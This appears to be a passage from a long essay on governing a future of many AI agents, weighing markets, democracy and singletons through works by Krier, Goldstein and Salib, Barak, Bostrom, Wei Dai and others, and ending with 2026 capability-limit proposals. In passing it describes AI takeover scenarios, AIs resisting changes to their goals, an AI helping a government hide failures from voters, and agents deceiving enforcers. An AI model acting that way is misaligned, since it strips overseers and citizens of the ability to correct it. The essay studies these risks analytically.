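Splitting AI into many agents may not prevent a very powerful system from emerging. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), which Krier co-wrote, argues that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of many specialized agents. None would be generally intelligent, but together they could do what no single one can, much as a company can build an aircraft that no employee could build alone. The agents might work within one organization or coordinate through prices.

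If this is right, testing each agent separately isn't enough. The paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Séb Krier, continued*, proposes fully or partly sealed-off economies where agents trade under strict market rules, with audits, reputation records and human oversight.

The contrast between one AI and many is not clear-cut, because a group of agents that coordinated well enough to overrule everyone else would be a singleton under Bostrom's definition, even if no company had set out to build one. Krier's bargaining agents would get steadily better at coordinating, which is the point of his proposal. Keeping the agents' economies separate would reduce the danger, but it would also prevent some of the deals he hopes for.

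### Risks that bargaining cannot price

Krier admits that bargaining can do little about somebody who wants to release a deadly virus, because such a person isn't looking for a deal and nobody could name a price for the end of civilization. The state must therefore forbid some actions outright. It also has to protect property and constitutional rights and enforce contracts, since the clean air fee is worthless if the trucking company can refuse to pay. He describes the state's role as changing from central planner to "framework guarantor", and he criticizes libertarians who want to do without a state.

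Krier says the resulting state would be much leaner than today's governments. It might employ fewer people and write fewer rules, but it would still need a great deal of power. Suppose 10 million people could follow a recipe for a devastating virus, and each year one in 10 million tried to use it. A state that stopped 90% of attempts would suffer a disaster about once every ten years, and one that stopped 99% about once a century. To stop that many, it might have to monitor laboratories, AI models or people closely. If only a thousand specialists could follow the recipe, or if clean indoor air stopped most viruses, a much weaker state would be enough.

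The state must also be able to overrule the strongest agent and the company behind it. A reader on the Cosmos Institute site worried that someone with a more powerful agent could trick the payment system and bribe whoever came to enforce the rules. To prevent this, the state would need AI at least as good as any private party's, or direct control over the computers that run private systems.

If one such state governed the whole world, it would be a singleton, though it would mostly enforce framework rules. Several states could share the job instead, but viruses cross borders, so every country with the relevant technology would have to enforce much the same ban. Krier's proposal therefore removes the central planner from most of economic life but does not settle whether the world needs a single authority to prevent catastrophe.

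Krier also discusses what Acemoglu calls the political Coase theorem. A ruler can promise not to abuse power, but nobody can enforce a contract against the ruler. Krier hopes that public prices and records would make theft by the state easier to see, and that automated audits would catch corruption. These measures would help as long as citizens could punish the abuses they saw. They would help much less if the state had automated its police and no longer depended on people's labour or taxes. Dividing the state's powers would give some protection, but only if the courts and auditors used AI systems that the rest of the government couldn't alter.

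## Goldstein and Salib's defence of markets and democracy for the far future

Krier relies on citizens to punish a government that abuses its power. Elections are the usual way to do this. Goldstein and Salib argue in *Liberalism Forever*, which also criticizes the long reflection and viatopia, that elections and markets will still be the best way to run a society in which AIs do most of the work and people have settled other stars. By liberalism they mean a market economy under a democratic government that corrects the market's failures.

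Goldstein and Salib take the standard arguments for markets and democracy and ask whether advanced AI, explosive growth and space settlement would undermine the conditions each argument depends on. They compare institutions without first settling which values are right or what the best future would contain.

Goldstein and Salib use Karl Marx as an example of how forecasts go wrong. He saw low wages and growing concentrations of capital, predicted a crisis, and wanted to replace the whole system. Instead, wages rose and voters built welfare states. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have guessed that a coal miner's descendants might work as ultrasound technicians. They suspect that people who worry about the far future are making Marx's mistake of projecting a harmful trend forward without allowing for how institutions will respond.

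The warning is fair, but the comparison has the same weakness as *Gaming the Future*'s claim that civilization is aligned with people. In the Britain Marx wrote about, only about one man in five could vote, and workers won the rest of their political power while factories and armies needed them.

### Getting information out of people

Goldstein and Salib's first argument for markets is Hayek's, to which they add a useful distinction between aggregating information and eliciting it. Aggregating means combining what people have already revealed, and they accept that AI may do this better than prices do. Eliciting means getting people to reveal the information. Someone who has to choose between three coffees at three prices shows how much she cares about the difference, which she might not have been able to tell a survey. On a stronger view, which they take from Hayek's 1968 lecture, there was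 no fact about what she would pay until she had to choose.

But a planner could open a shop, post prices and watch what people buy, much as Lange's planning board would have done. Finding out what shoppers want therefore requires letting them choose, but not necessarily private ownership. Ownership matters more for machines and mines, because a manager who risks the state's money reveals less about what he expects than an owner who risks his own.

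### Could a perfect planner do better?

Goldstein and Salib also argue that an AI planner could not beat the market even if it had all the information it needed, there were nothing left to invent, and it wanted everyone to do well. They base this on the two fundamental theorems of welfare economics.

Both theorems concern *Pareto efficiency*. An allocation of goods is Pareto efficient if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. If Ann has only apples, Ben has only pears, and both would like to swap some, their allocation is inefficient. They can trade until no further swap would benefit both.

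The first theorem states that a competitive market in equilibrium is Pareto efficient, provided that:

- there is a market for everything people care about, including future goods and insurance against every risk;
- buyers and sellers know all the relevant facts about what they trade;
- nobody is big enough to influence prices;
- no trade harms or benefits outsiders;
- people always want a little more of something.

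The second theorem states that a market can reach *any* Pareto-efficient allocation if the government first redistributes wealth in the right way. It needs further assumptions, including that there are no large economies of scale.

If all this holds, the planner can't make one person better off than the market does without making someone else worse off. But the planner can reach the same allocations, so neither is better. Goldstein and Salib admit that the planner would be better if it cost less to run, though they expect the market's costs to be low by then too.

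Pareto efficiency is also a low standard. Suppose Ann and Ben have $100 between them, and each one's well-being is the square root of their income.

| Division | Ann's well-being | Ben's well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann $99, Ben $1 | 9.95 | 1.00 | 10.95 |
| $50 each | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |

Both divisions are Pareto efficient. Moving from the first to the second raises total well-being by 29%, but it makes Ann worse off, so the first theorem gives no reason to prefer it. An economy in which one AI owned everything and wanted to keep it could be Pareto efficient too.

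Goldstein and Salib know this, and propose that the government tax the rich and give to the poor. The second theorem supports them only if the tax doesn't change what people do. A tax on earnings doesn't meet this condition, because some people will work less. A tax on the *ability* to earn would, but the government would have to know everyone's ability, and people would have good reason to hide theirs. So for the market to match the perfect planner on fairness as well as efficiency, the government needs much of the perfect planner's knowledge.

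Socialists have used the same mathematics. Stiglitz argues in *Whither Socialism?* that this model of the economy may have wrongly encouraged people to believe that market socialism could work. He thinks that if the model really described capitalism, it would also support Lange's scheme, since a planning board that posted the right prices would get the same results. According to David Prychitko's review of the book, Stiglitz also relies on theorems he proved with Bruce Greenwald, which show that where information is imperfect and some markets are missing, a government could in principle make some people better off without making anyone worse off. Prychitko complains that Stiglitz never explains how people would restrain a government with that much to do.

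The theorems don't explain very well why capitalism beat communism, either. Murrell (1991), in *Can Neoclassical Economics Underpin the Reform of Centrally Planned Economies?*, quotes Kenneth Arrow, one of the economists who proved the theorems. Without markets for future goods, a fully rational investor has to predict what every other investor will do, which takes as much information as a central planner would need. Arrow concluded that the market's superiority over planning then "disappears".

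Murrell also collected studies of how close producers came to the most they could make with their technology and materials. Soviet cotton refineries reached about 93%, compared with 90% for a sample of American power stations. In a study of farming under both systems, the Soviet regions scored 93% and the market economies 92%. Most such studies compare producers only with the best in their own country, and none measures whether a country made the right things. But the figures suggest that wasteful production did not ruin the Soviet economy. Murrell thinks economists must look beyond these theorems for the explanation, and he stresses how new industries appear and failing firms close. This is close to what Hayek meant by discovery, which the thought experiment about the perfect planner leaves out.

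An economy built on AI would also fit the theorems' assumptions poorly. If a developer spends $10 billion training a model that can answer questions for a cent each, the efficient price is one cent, and at that price the developer never recovers the $10 billion. To stay in business, it needs a subsidy or enough market power to charge more. Scientific discoveries have the same problem, and Goldstein and Salib recommend patents, prizes and subsidies for them. They also expect AI to make it easy to bargain over pollution and other side effects, but easier communication does not remove the private information that made deals fail in the previous section.

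Goldstein and Salib are less worried than MacAskill about who reaches the resources of space first. They argue that trade moves resources to the people who value them most, regardless of who first owned them, and that neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its industry now. This answers worries about waste better than worries about power, because the first owner keeps the proceeds of every sale. Standard Oil also lost its position partly because the American government broke it up in 1911, and a company that owned a solar system might be harder to break up.

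MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also worry that trade itself could stop. If two civilizations each want as many stars as possible, value every star equally and don't mind waiting, any star one gains is a star the other loses. Goldstein and Salib reply that the two can still specialize. One might study propulsion while the other learns to turn matter into computers, and both would gain by sharing the results, because each year of delay puts more of the universe permanently out of reach. This seems right, although it gives neither side a reason to give up a star it already has.

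Goldstein and Salib give the best reason for rejecting the perfect planner almost as an afterthought. They remark that nobody can base policy on the assumption of a perfect AI overlord, an argument that doesn't depend on the theorems.

### Whether anyone has to care about good things

In the theorems, people are better off when they get more of what they prefer, so Goldstein and Salib disagree with Carlsmith (2025), who assumes in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* that a good future needs at least some power in the hands of agents who care about good things. They argue that markets raise welfare even when everyone in them is selfish, as when bakers feed people in order to make a living. They conclude that moral progress isn't essential to their case, and that even a permanent lock-in of today's values might be compatible with the best future we can expect.

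Carlsmith called his assumption "not obvious", but he gave a reason for it when an audience member suggested that AI might develop the way markets do, by competing to please people. He replied that markets satisfy preferences in proportion to the money behind them. He imagined an economy of unconscious AIs in which one wants staples and another wants paper clips. They trade successfully and build new factories, but nothing in the economy benefits anyone who can feel.

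It matters whether you compare the future with the present or with what it could have been. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold and people own 1% of it. They are ten times as rich as people are today, but the other 99% goes to whatever the AIs want. If those AIs feel nothing, nearly all the resources in the universe that people could have used have gone into things like paperclips that nobody enjoys. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that lock-in is more worrying if welfare isn't just a matter of preferences. If they defended their view by refusing to count the preferences of unconscious AIs, an efficient market might produce very little welfare, and it would matter a great deal who had the money.

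The history of child labour in Britain supports Carlsmith to some extent. Britain began to restrict child labour in its textile mills in the early nineteenth century, when the children had neither votes nor money. The children depended on adults who cared about them to change the law, and purely selfish voters might not have changed it.

The two sides are closer on policy. When another audience member compared Carlsmith's conclusion to the targeted limits that liberal democracies place on competition, Carlsmith agreed that he was not departing far from that approach. He is less confident that such societies will keep winning, and pointed out that their success over the past hundred years is a small sample for judging every possible political system.

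### Voting out failures

Goldstein and Salib concede that one popular argument for democracy will get weaker once machines can accurately predict the effects of a policy. The argument is that a large electorate will almost certainly choose the better option if each voter is more likely than not to do so.

The argument from error correction is stronger. Voters only need to notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge, even though they may know too little to choose the best policy. A toy model with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose a new government is equally likely to be good or bad. At each election, voters judge the government correctly 70% of the time. They keep it if they think it is good and otherwise replace it with a new one drawn at the same odds. In the long run, good governments hold office 70% of the time. If only one new government in five is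 good, elections still raise the share of time under good government from 20% to about 37%.

Goldstein and Salib think this argument will get stronger, because the future will be harder to predict than the past was and a dictator might live for centuries. The argument also supports the fourth premise of the central-planning critique, that nobody could correct a dominant AI's mistakes. But it counts only against rulers nobody can remove, not against singletons in general, because a singleton could hold elections, as Bostrom's democratic world republic would.

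The model has two weak points. It depends on voters being able to see what is going wrong. If an AI helped the government conceal its failures until voters judged no better than chance, elections would achieve nothing. The model also depends on elections surviving bad governments. If each bad government in the first version of the model had a 5% chance of abolishing elections for good, the system would have slightly worse than even odds of lasting 50 terms.

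Goldstein and Salib draw on a model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to explain why a government might leave elections in place. In the model, the rich give the poor the vote to avoid a revolution. Promising higher taxes on the rich isn't enough, because the poor know that the rich may break that promise once the danger has passed, while the vote is harder to take back. This works only while a revolution remains possible. Goldstein and Salib suggest that it may remain possible, because new technology could put powerful weapons within ordinary people's reach. This is an uncomfortable basis for democracy, since a government that feared such weapons would also have a strong pretext for watching everybody.

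They also use *selectorate theory*, which explains what rulers do by how many supporters they need to stay in power. Suppose a ruler has $10 billion to spend. If he needs 1,000 generals and officials, he can give each of them $10 million. If he needs 20 million voters, he can give each only $500, and they would probably prefer good hospitals. Democracies therefore tend to provide public goods even when their leaders care only about winning.

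The same theory helps explain Buterin's fear of robot soldiers, because a ruler whose soldiers and officials are all loyal AIs needs hardly any human supporters. In an interview with Moorhouse for the research organization Forethought, Goldstein and Salib discussed how this could make autocracy more competitive. In the paper, they reply that the AIs may have their own goals, so a ruler would still have to bargain with them. But he wouldn't have to bargain with AIs that are aligned with him. If they aren't, he would have to make concessions to them, but perhaps not to the public.

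### Whether lock-in needs a precedent

*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the technical case that lock-in is possible. Laws and scriptures lose their original meaning as each generation reinterprets them, but a digital mind can be copied exactly, and error correction can keep the copies exact for an extremely long time. An institution staffed by such minds could store the ones that best understood its founding values and wake them to settle hard cases. It could also compare its working AIs with the stored originals and reset any that had drifted. With copies in many places, no single accident would destroy it.

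In the lock-in scenario, most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create such an institution and let it defend itself. Goldstein and Salib object that this assumes a "dominant institution" with unchallenged military and economic power, and that no such institution has ever existed. They regard lock-in as more a political question than a technological one. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights exist to prevent that kind of dominance, and Goldstein and Salib don't see why people who enjoy these protections would agree to give them up. Groups that disagree could make a deal and build AIs to enforce it forever, but contracts and laws already let people make commitments as long and as strong as they like.

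The lack of a precedent for dominance is good evidence only if whatever prevented dominance in the past will keep preventing it. Some of the obstacles were human. Rulers died and their heirs quarrelled, officials stole, and soldiers disobeyed. The coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed partly because an elite unit would not storm the Russian parliament. AIs that did the work of soldiers and officials could remove these obstacles, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe.

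Rival states might still be an obstacle, since they have armies and nuclear weapons and would have AIs too. History is therefore still decent evidence that no government will easily conquer the rest, unless one gets far ahead. It is much weaker evidence that people could overthrow their own government if it had an automated army. Goldstein and Salib also limit their claim to AGI that emerges in liberal democracies, but several of the leading developers are in China.

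A company with a large lead, or a president with a loyal robot army, could also take power without persuading anyone to sign a treaty, and so without the broad agreement that Goldstein and Salib find implausible.

### Voters who can be copied

Goldstein and Salib favour giving votes to AIs that have values of their own, but they raise a serious problem with doing so. AIs are cheap to copy, and their makers can adjust their preferences. If every AI had a vote, AIs could soon outnumber people, and whoever bought the most computing power could win every election. At $10 a copy, for example, $1 billion, perhaps less than the price of a large data centre, would buy 100 million voters.

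They suggest several remedies and recommend writing many of them into the constitution, so that an ordinary majority could not repeal them:

- *Deny the vote to AIs that serve a particular person.* Such an AI would only give its owner a second vote. But somebody has to tell these AIs from independent ones, and owners would have a strong reason to coach theirs.
- *Cap the AIs' total share of the vote.* A united bloc could still be very powerful. If AIs held 20% of the vote and all voted the same way, they would need the support of only 37.5% of human voters to win.
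- *Limit how many AIs anyone may create.* This would require inspecting data centres, because an owner could make copies in secret.
- *Require variety or liberal values.* New AIs would have to differ at random in their politics, or come with a basic commitment to liberalism.

The last remedy is surprising in a paper that treats liberalism as a way to avoid questions about the right values. A constitution requiring every new AI to hold liberal values would fix part of the alignment target for all future minds, and the constitutional protection that stops people from gaming the rule would also make it hard to correct. Liberal values are far narrower than a complete theory of the good, and people who disagree about nearly everything else might accept them. But people alive today would still be deciding what later minds should value, which Hanson objects to.

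Capping AIs' share of the vote might also be unjust. If AIs can suffer and there are a trillion of them, limiting them to a fifth of the vote would look much like earlier restrictions on who could vote. Goldstein and Salib say the right rules depend partly on whether AIs have well-being that matters morally, and they leave that question open.

### Barak on who should be in charge

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety and has ties to Harvard and OpenAI, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on economics. *All Watched Over* (Barak, 2026) takes its title from a 1967 Richard Brautigan poem about "machines of loving grace", a phrase that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used as the title of an essay. Amodei suggested there, very tentatively, that AI systems might one day distribute resources to people according to what the AIs thought it made sense to reward. Barak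 thinks this makes the AI a parent looking after human children, which seems to him a lot like a benevolent dictator.

The Californian computer enthusiasts who loved the poem in the 1970s thought small, cheap machines could free people from the giant computers of companies such as IBM, and their movement led to the Apple II. Barak admits that AI is moving in the opposite direction, because more intelligence takes more computing power and ever larger data centres. He fears that power will become concentrated by default, but thinks people and legislators can still decide otherwise. He believes that no single entity should be in charge, not even a well-aligned AI, and that a model's personality, however good, can't replace the democratic process.

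Barak's objection, unlike Hayek's, would apply even to an AI parent that knew everything about its children. He also answers people who want one careful company or government to control AI for safety's sake. America did have Soviet spies in the McCarthy years, and the National Security Agency was pursuing terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there, but Barak thinks hindsight shows that the loss of freedom wasn't worth it. He does want safeguards, based on evidence about the risks and what works.

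Like Hanson's advice to wait, this works only for dangers that a society can survive. People could decide later that the hunt for spies had gone too far, but after an engineered pandemic or an AI takeover there might be nobody left to judge. Governments do exaggerate threats, as Barak says, but that doesn't mean they will exaggerate this one.

He also doubts that market forces will push people into giving up control, because he thinks the economy is ultimately about what humans value. Here he assumes that humans will still be the ones with the money, as Carlsmith's example of staples and paper clips shows.

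Barak ends by warning that centralized means may not lead to a decentralized future, just as bloody revolutions often produce authoritarian governments. This warning applies to most plans for a temporary monopoly, including the "Plan C" that Buterin criticized. Barak therefore wants developers to distribute power from the start, in how they build and deploy AI. He doesn't explain how they could do this while the best systems need the largest data centres. Antitrust law or public ownership of computing power might help, but both would give the government more control over AI, and voters would have to be able to remove that government if it misused that control.

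## The evolutionary case for a singleton

Hanson, Buterin, Krier, and Goldstein and Salib disagree about much, but they all want many agents to keep competing under shared rules. Bostrom thinks the competition itself may be the danger. Given enough time, it favours the agents best at surviving and multiplying, and those agents may lack most of what people value. Property rights and elections would not obviously prevent this, because it can happen without anyone stealing or rigging a vote.

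### What competition could weed out

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom challenges the assumption that evolution tends to produce richer and more worthwhile forms of life. He imagines minds that run on computers and can therefore be copied and edited.

Such minds might outsource so many of their functions that they cease to exist. Suppose a mind finds that it can hire a standard program that does arithmetic better than it can, then another for planning and another for negotiating. Each step is profitable, but the result could be a highly productive network of programs in which nobody is conscious. Or the minds might stay conscious but give up everything that doesn't help them compete. People may dance and tell jokes partly because this once impressed mates and allies. A mind that can prove its abilities with a certificate has no such reason to dance, and the most competitive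 life might consist of endless repetitive work.

Bostrom's remedy is to change what competition rewards, for example by taxing agents that lack the traits people value and subsidizing agents that have them. One country acting alone couldn't sustain this policy, because it would handicap its own agents against everyone else's. He therefore thinks that, under some conditions, only a singleton could do it.

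In his later note on singletons, Bostrom adds other problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve. Arms races are costly even when they don't end in war. One state might get superintelligence first and take most of the world's resources. Colonists racing each other into space might burn up much of what they find there to travel faster. That last prediction comes from a model published in 1998 by Hanson, who doesn't share Bostrom's enthusiasm for a singleton as the solution.

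Bostrom claims only that we have no firm reason to expect evolution to lead in good directions, and he doesn't show that it will lead in bad ones. But a simple calculation shows that even fairly weak evolutionary pressure can matter.

### Falling behind by one percentage point

Suppose two lineages of AIs start out equally wealthy. One puts everything into growth and grows 10% per period. The other grows 9%, because it spends a little on other things, such as music or looking after people.

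| Periods | Slower lineage's share of the total | Its wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 100 | 29% | about 5,500 times |
| 500 | 1% | about 5 × 10¹⁸ times |

The slower lineage never gets poorer, and if resources were unlimited, it could enjoy its music and ignore its neighbour. But no real economy can grow 10¹⁸-fold many times over. Once resources run out, a lineage with 1% of the wealth has 1% of everything there is. By then the faster lineage is about 96 times as large and could probably take the rest if nothing stopped it.

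Wei Dai, a computer engineer who proposed a forerunner of Bitcoin, applies similar reasoning to AI safety. Whenever a new kind of AI appears, developers who want to stay in control of it have to work out how. They can't do much of this in advance, because the methods depend on how the AI works. Other developers will deploy it immediately, because they are in a hurry or think their values are simple enough to pass on without extra work. AIs are easy to copy, so even a short delay lets the uncontrolled ones fill most of the profitable niches. Wei Dai thinks only a singleton can prevent this.

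In the growth example, suppose the careful developers grow at 10% like everyone else but lose one period in every ten to safety work. They hold 28% of the total after 100 periods and slightly less than 1% after 500, almost as if they had grown at 9% throughout.

Hanson's reliance on law doesn't answer this. Even if people's existing property on Earth stays secure, as Wei Dai is willing to assume, their share of the universe would shrink, because most of the new wealth would go to AIs that nobody controls or that have simple values.

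Wei Dai's argument is weaker where safety work pays for itself. A bank won't buy an AI that invents transactions, so a developer gains nothing by failing to prevent this. The argument applies best to work whose benefits customers can't see, such as checking whether an AI that behaves well now would still behave well if it could seize power.

### Alexander and Hanson on competition

Scott Alexander made the general fear famous in his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each runs a filter that keeps the water clean. An owner who switches his filter off saves $300 a month and loses about $1 to the extra pollution, so the owners switch off their filters one by one until pollution wipes out everyone's profits. Alexander fears that competition will eventually destroy art, love and philosophy in the same way, and he hopes that a single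 superintelligence with human values will prevent it.

Hanson replied that competition has shaped life on Earth for four billion years, including half a billion years of creatures with brains, and that on average their lives seem to have been worth living. Competition also produced the values Alexander wants to protect, and Hanson accepts that those values will keep changing. If his descendants communicate by text and lose interest in music, he won't consider that terrible enough to justify creating an AI god, which might decay, destroy civilization or forbid anyone to leave for the stars. He would rather people tested solutions to shared problems on a small scale and copied the ones that work.

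Hanson is right that competition can't be hostile to everything people care about, since it produced creatures who love music. But nobody could edit those creatures' minds. Evolution could not remove an ape's capacity for pleasure while leaving its ability to find fruit. If engineers can separate the two, four billion years of evolution is weaker evidence than Hanson thinks. It is also debatable whether most animal lives have been worth living, since in many species nearly all the young die soon after birth.

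Hanson conceded that the gamble on an AI god might make sense if every alternative led to almost no value. The growth example seems to describe such an alternative, but it assumes that the slower lineage starts spending immediately and never stops.

### Growing first and spending later

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-In*, pointed out in 2012 that an agent with good values could wait to act on them until it had finished expanding. He imagined two civilizations that set out to colonize the universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy people, while the Locusts only want to spread. The Eudaimonians can copy the Locusts' strategy until there is nothing left to claim, and then start creating happy people.

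This slows them very little. A probe that can build more probes around a distant star already has to carry an AI, engines, fuel and a vast store of technical knowledge. Adding instructions about what to do at the end might slow it by one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, which matters less than chance collisions with meteorites. Because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within a few billion light years are within reach, so the race ends before this delay becomes fatal, as it eventually would if space were infinite.

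In the growth example, a lineage that grew at 10% for 400 periods and at 9% for the last 100 would finish with 29% of the total instead of 1%. If it grew at 10% until the end, it would finish with half.

The argument assumes that the patient agents make up a good share of the first wave of colonists, that they can defend what they claim, and that their goals survive billions of years of copying. For the last assumption, Shulman relies on the same error correction that makes value lock-in possible. Critics of a fixed alignment target might object to probes that carry today's idea of happiness to every galaxy. To address this, Shulman suggests having the probes obey later instructions that travel behind them.

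Shulman's reply also assumes that good things can wait. That seems reasonable for galaxies, but less so for people who live during the race. If winning takes ten thousand years of joyless work, the rewards come too late for those who did the work. Developers also can't postpone safety, because an AI built carelessly to keep up may resist changes to its goals when the race is over. The reply therefore works much better against Bostrom's argument than against Wei Dai's.

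### Three ways to avoid an evolutionary future

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future might still turn out well. Competition that somebody sets up for a purpose, such as an election or a regulated market, doesn't make a future evolutionary.

Assadi's historical example is farming. It fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers outnumbered their neighbours and tended to win fights over territory. But early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers. Over thousands of years nearly everybody ended up farming, though few would have chosen it. This is a useful corrective to Hanson. Farming eventually made orchestras and hospitals possible, but only long after the people who lived through the change had died.

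Competition can look weaker today than it is. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer, and they survive the expense. Assadi thinks this freedom to make inefficient choices may be temporary. Most people now live far above subsistence, but wealth per head can't rise forever, and population growth could bring it down again. Technology also changes so fast that no single way of life has time to crowd out the rest before conditions change. If progress ever stops, selection will have enough time to eliminate the less competitive ones.

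He argues that any of three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defence. If a future without any of them would certainly be evolutionary, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

If each of the three has an even chance, assuming the previous ones have failed, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5%. For it to be below 1%, each would need to be about 80% likely, or one would need to be nearly certain. These figures assume that humanity neither goes extinct nor loses control to AIs first. If there is a 20% chance that one of these happens first, the 12.5% falls to 10%.

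The formula depends on the word "certainly", because the true probability could be lower than the product if competition might happen to lead somewhere people would have chosen anyway. The formula is still a good way to test anyone who dismisses the problem, because they have to say which of the three factors they are counting on.

A world government might form voluntarily or by conquest, but there has never been one. Assadi observes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. That estimate is too high, because Britain's economy grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same gain would take a country from 15% to about 75%. Reaching 95% would take a relative gain of more than 100-fold. Even 95% might not be enough against a rival with nuclear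 weapons. Other countries treat North Korea as a serious threat, for example, although its income is about a twentieth of South Korea's.

Assadi's example of coordination without a government is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s its fishers limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved over by one spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the best places, and the fishers policed the system themselves. Larger groups have also coordinated, as when governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But the fishers could see each other's boats, and coordination is much harder when the parties hide their strength or can't bind themselves to keep a promise.

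A strong defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary, as Buterin hopes. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life for thousands of years because no farmers had ships that could reach them. The expansion of space may isolate groups of galaxies from each other in the same way, but not for tens of billions of years.

### A singleton that enforces only a few limits

Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument but dislikes central planning might want a singleton that enforces a few limits and leaves markets alone. Whether this singleton would avoid the knowledge problem depends on what the limits are for. The table shows three rules it might apply to the lineages in the growth example.

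| Rule | What the singleton has to know | Effect on the slower lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Ban violence and theft | Who attacked or robbed whom | Keeps its wealth, but its share falls to 1% |
| Tax the faster lineage 0.9% of its wealth each period | Whether the slower lineage's spending is worth protecting | Keeps half the total |
| Divide unclaimed resources in advance | What there is and who should get it | Keeps whatever share it receives |

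A ban on violence requires very little knowledge, so Hayek's followers can accept it. But it does nothing about the problem in this example, because the faster lineage never attacks anybody.

The tax solves the problem but brings Hayek's argument back. A lineage that spends 1% on music and one that loses 1% to bad management grow at the same rate. The singleton has to tell them apart to avoid subsidizing failure, and Hayek thought we need competition to do that. Bostrom's plan to reward valued traits requires this kind of judgment about every way of life, including ones nobody has invented yet. In a footnote, Assadi concedes that choosing the future takes coordination and a great deal of knowledge about long-run consequences that humanity may never have.

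Dividing resources in advance looks more promising. If each lineage owns half the stars, neither has to race for them, and the singleton doesn't have to judge how anyone lives. This also answers Wei Dai's worry, which was about new wealth, not existing property. But the faster lineage could buy the slower one's stars. The singleton could forbid sales and allow only leases that expire, which would preserve some of the benefits of trade. It would still have to decide who gets what at the beginning, when it knows least. A singleton that steers evolution less needs to know less, but it also does less about the danger it was meant to address.

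Hanson has suggested that a world government could learn more through *futarchy*, a system he invented in which voters choose measurable goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. Traders can profit from what they know, so a central authority could draw on scattered knowledge without collecting it all. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson now worries that this might work too well. He thinks today's forms of government could not manage a whole world for long, but a world futarchy might. If its goal were to last as long as possible and keep its residents happy, it could suppress every rival while the human population, though comfortable, shrank towards extinction.

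Markets inside a singleton could make it competent without making its goals any better, so the knowledge problem might not protect us from it. Bets in these markets would show which policy raises the chosen measure, but not whether the measure leaves out something important.

A singleton that starts out modest might also not stay that way. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a global tyranny could be unusually stable. It would have no rivals to overtake it, and its rulers would find a rule against all change easier to apply than one against only the changes that threatened them. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton might use evolutionary methods internally to maintain diversity, which could slow the decay Hanson expects. But the singleton would choose which experiments to allow, and it might not allow any that could replace it.

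### Capability limits without a singleton

The companies building the most powerful AIs are now trying to coordinate without any authority above them. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, then asked developers in a 22 November essay to agree on shared measures of progress.

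On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a fuller proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far AI can exceed human intelligence, and to raise the limits as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people could still monitor what the AI was doing. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond our control if it were far beyond our understanding. They also want many companies to succeed, with no single winner.

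Their explanation of why limits must be shared sounds a lot like Wei Dai's. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and says the pause set it back against competitors. It couldn't tell whether other laboratories were being equally careful. If capability doubled every three months, a company that waited 90 days by itself would fall to half its rivals' level, but no company would fall behind if they all waited.

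Altman and Brockman would measure capability partly by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options, so lower is better. OpenAI has started publishing its own figures.

In Assadi's terms, this is an attempt at strong multilateral coordination, and it faces the usual obstacles. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Pachocki has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step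 reasoning.

Assadi describes a contest that shows how serious the checking problem can be. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to hide a deliberate flaw in software for a nuclear disarmament treaty. The program was supposed to confirm that an object was a real warhead before a country got credit for dismantling it. The winning entry quietly changed how much of the data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass. If experts can miss such a trick in code they can read, a company's private measurements deserve even less trust.

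Amodei wants to rely on the law instead. On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, he set out five principles for legislation. Diario TI reports that public agencies or licensed testers would examine models and could block their training or release. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure, but he doesn't think companies can regulate themselves.

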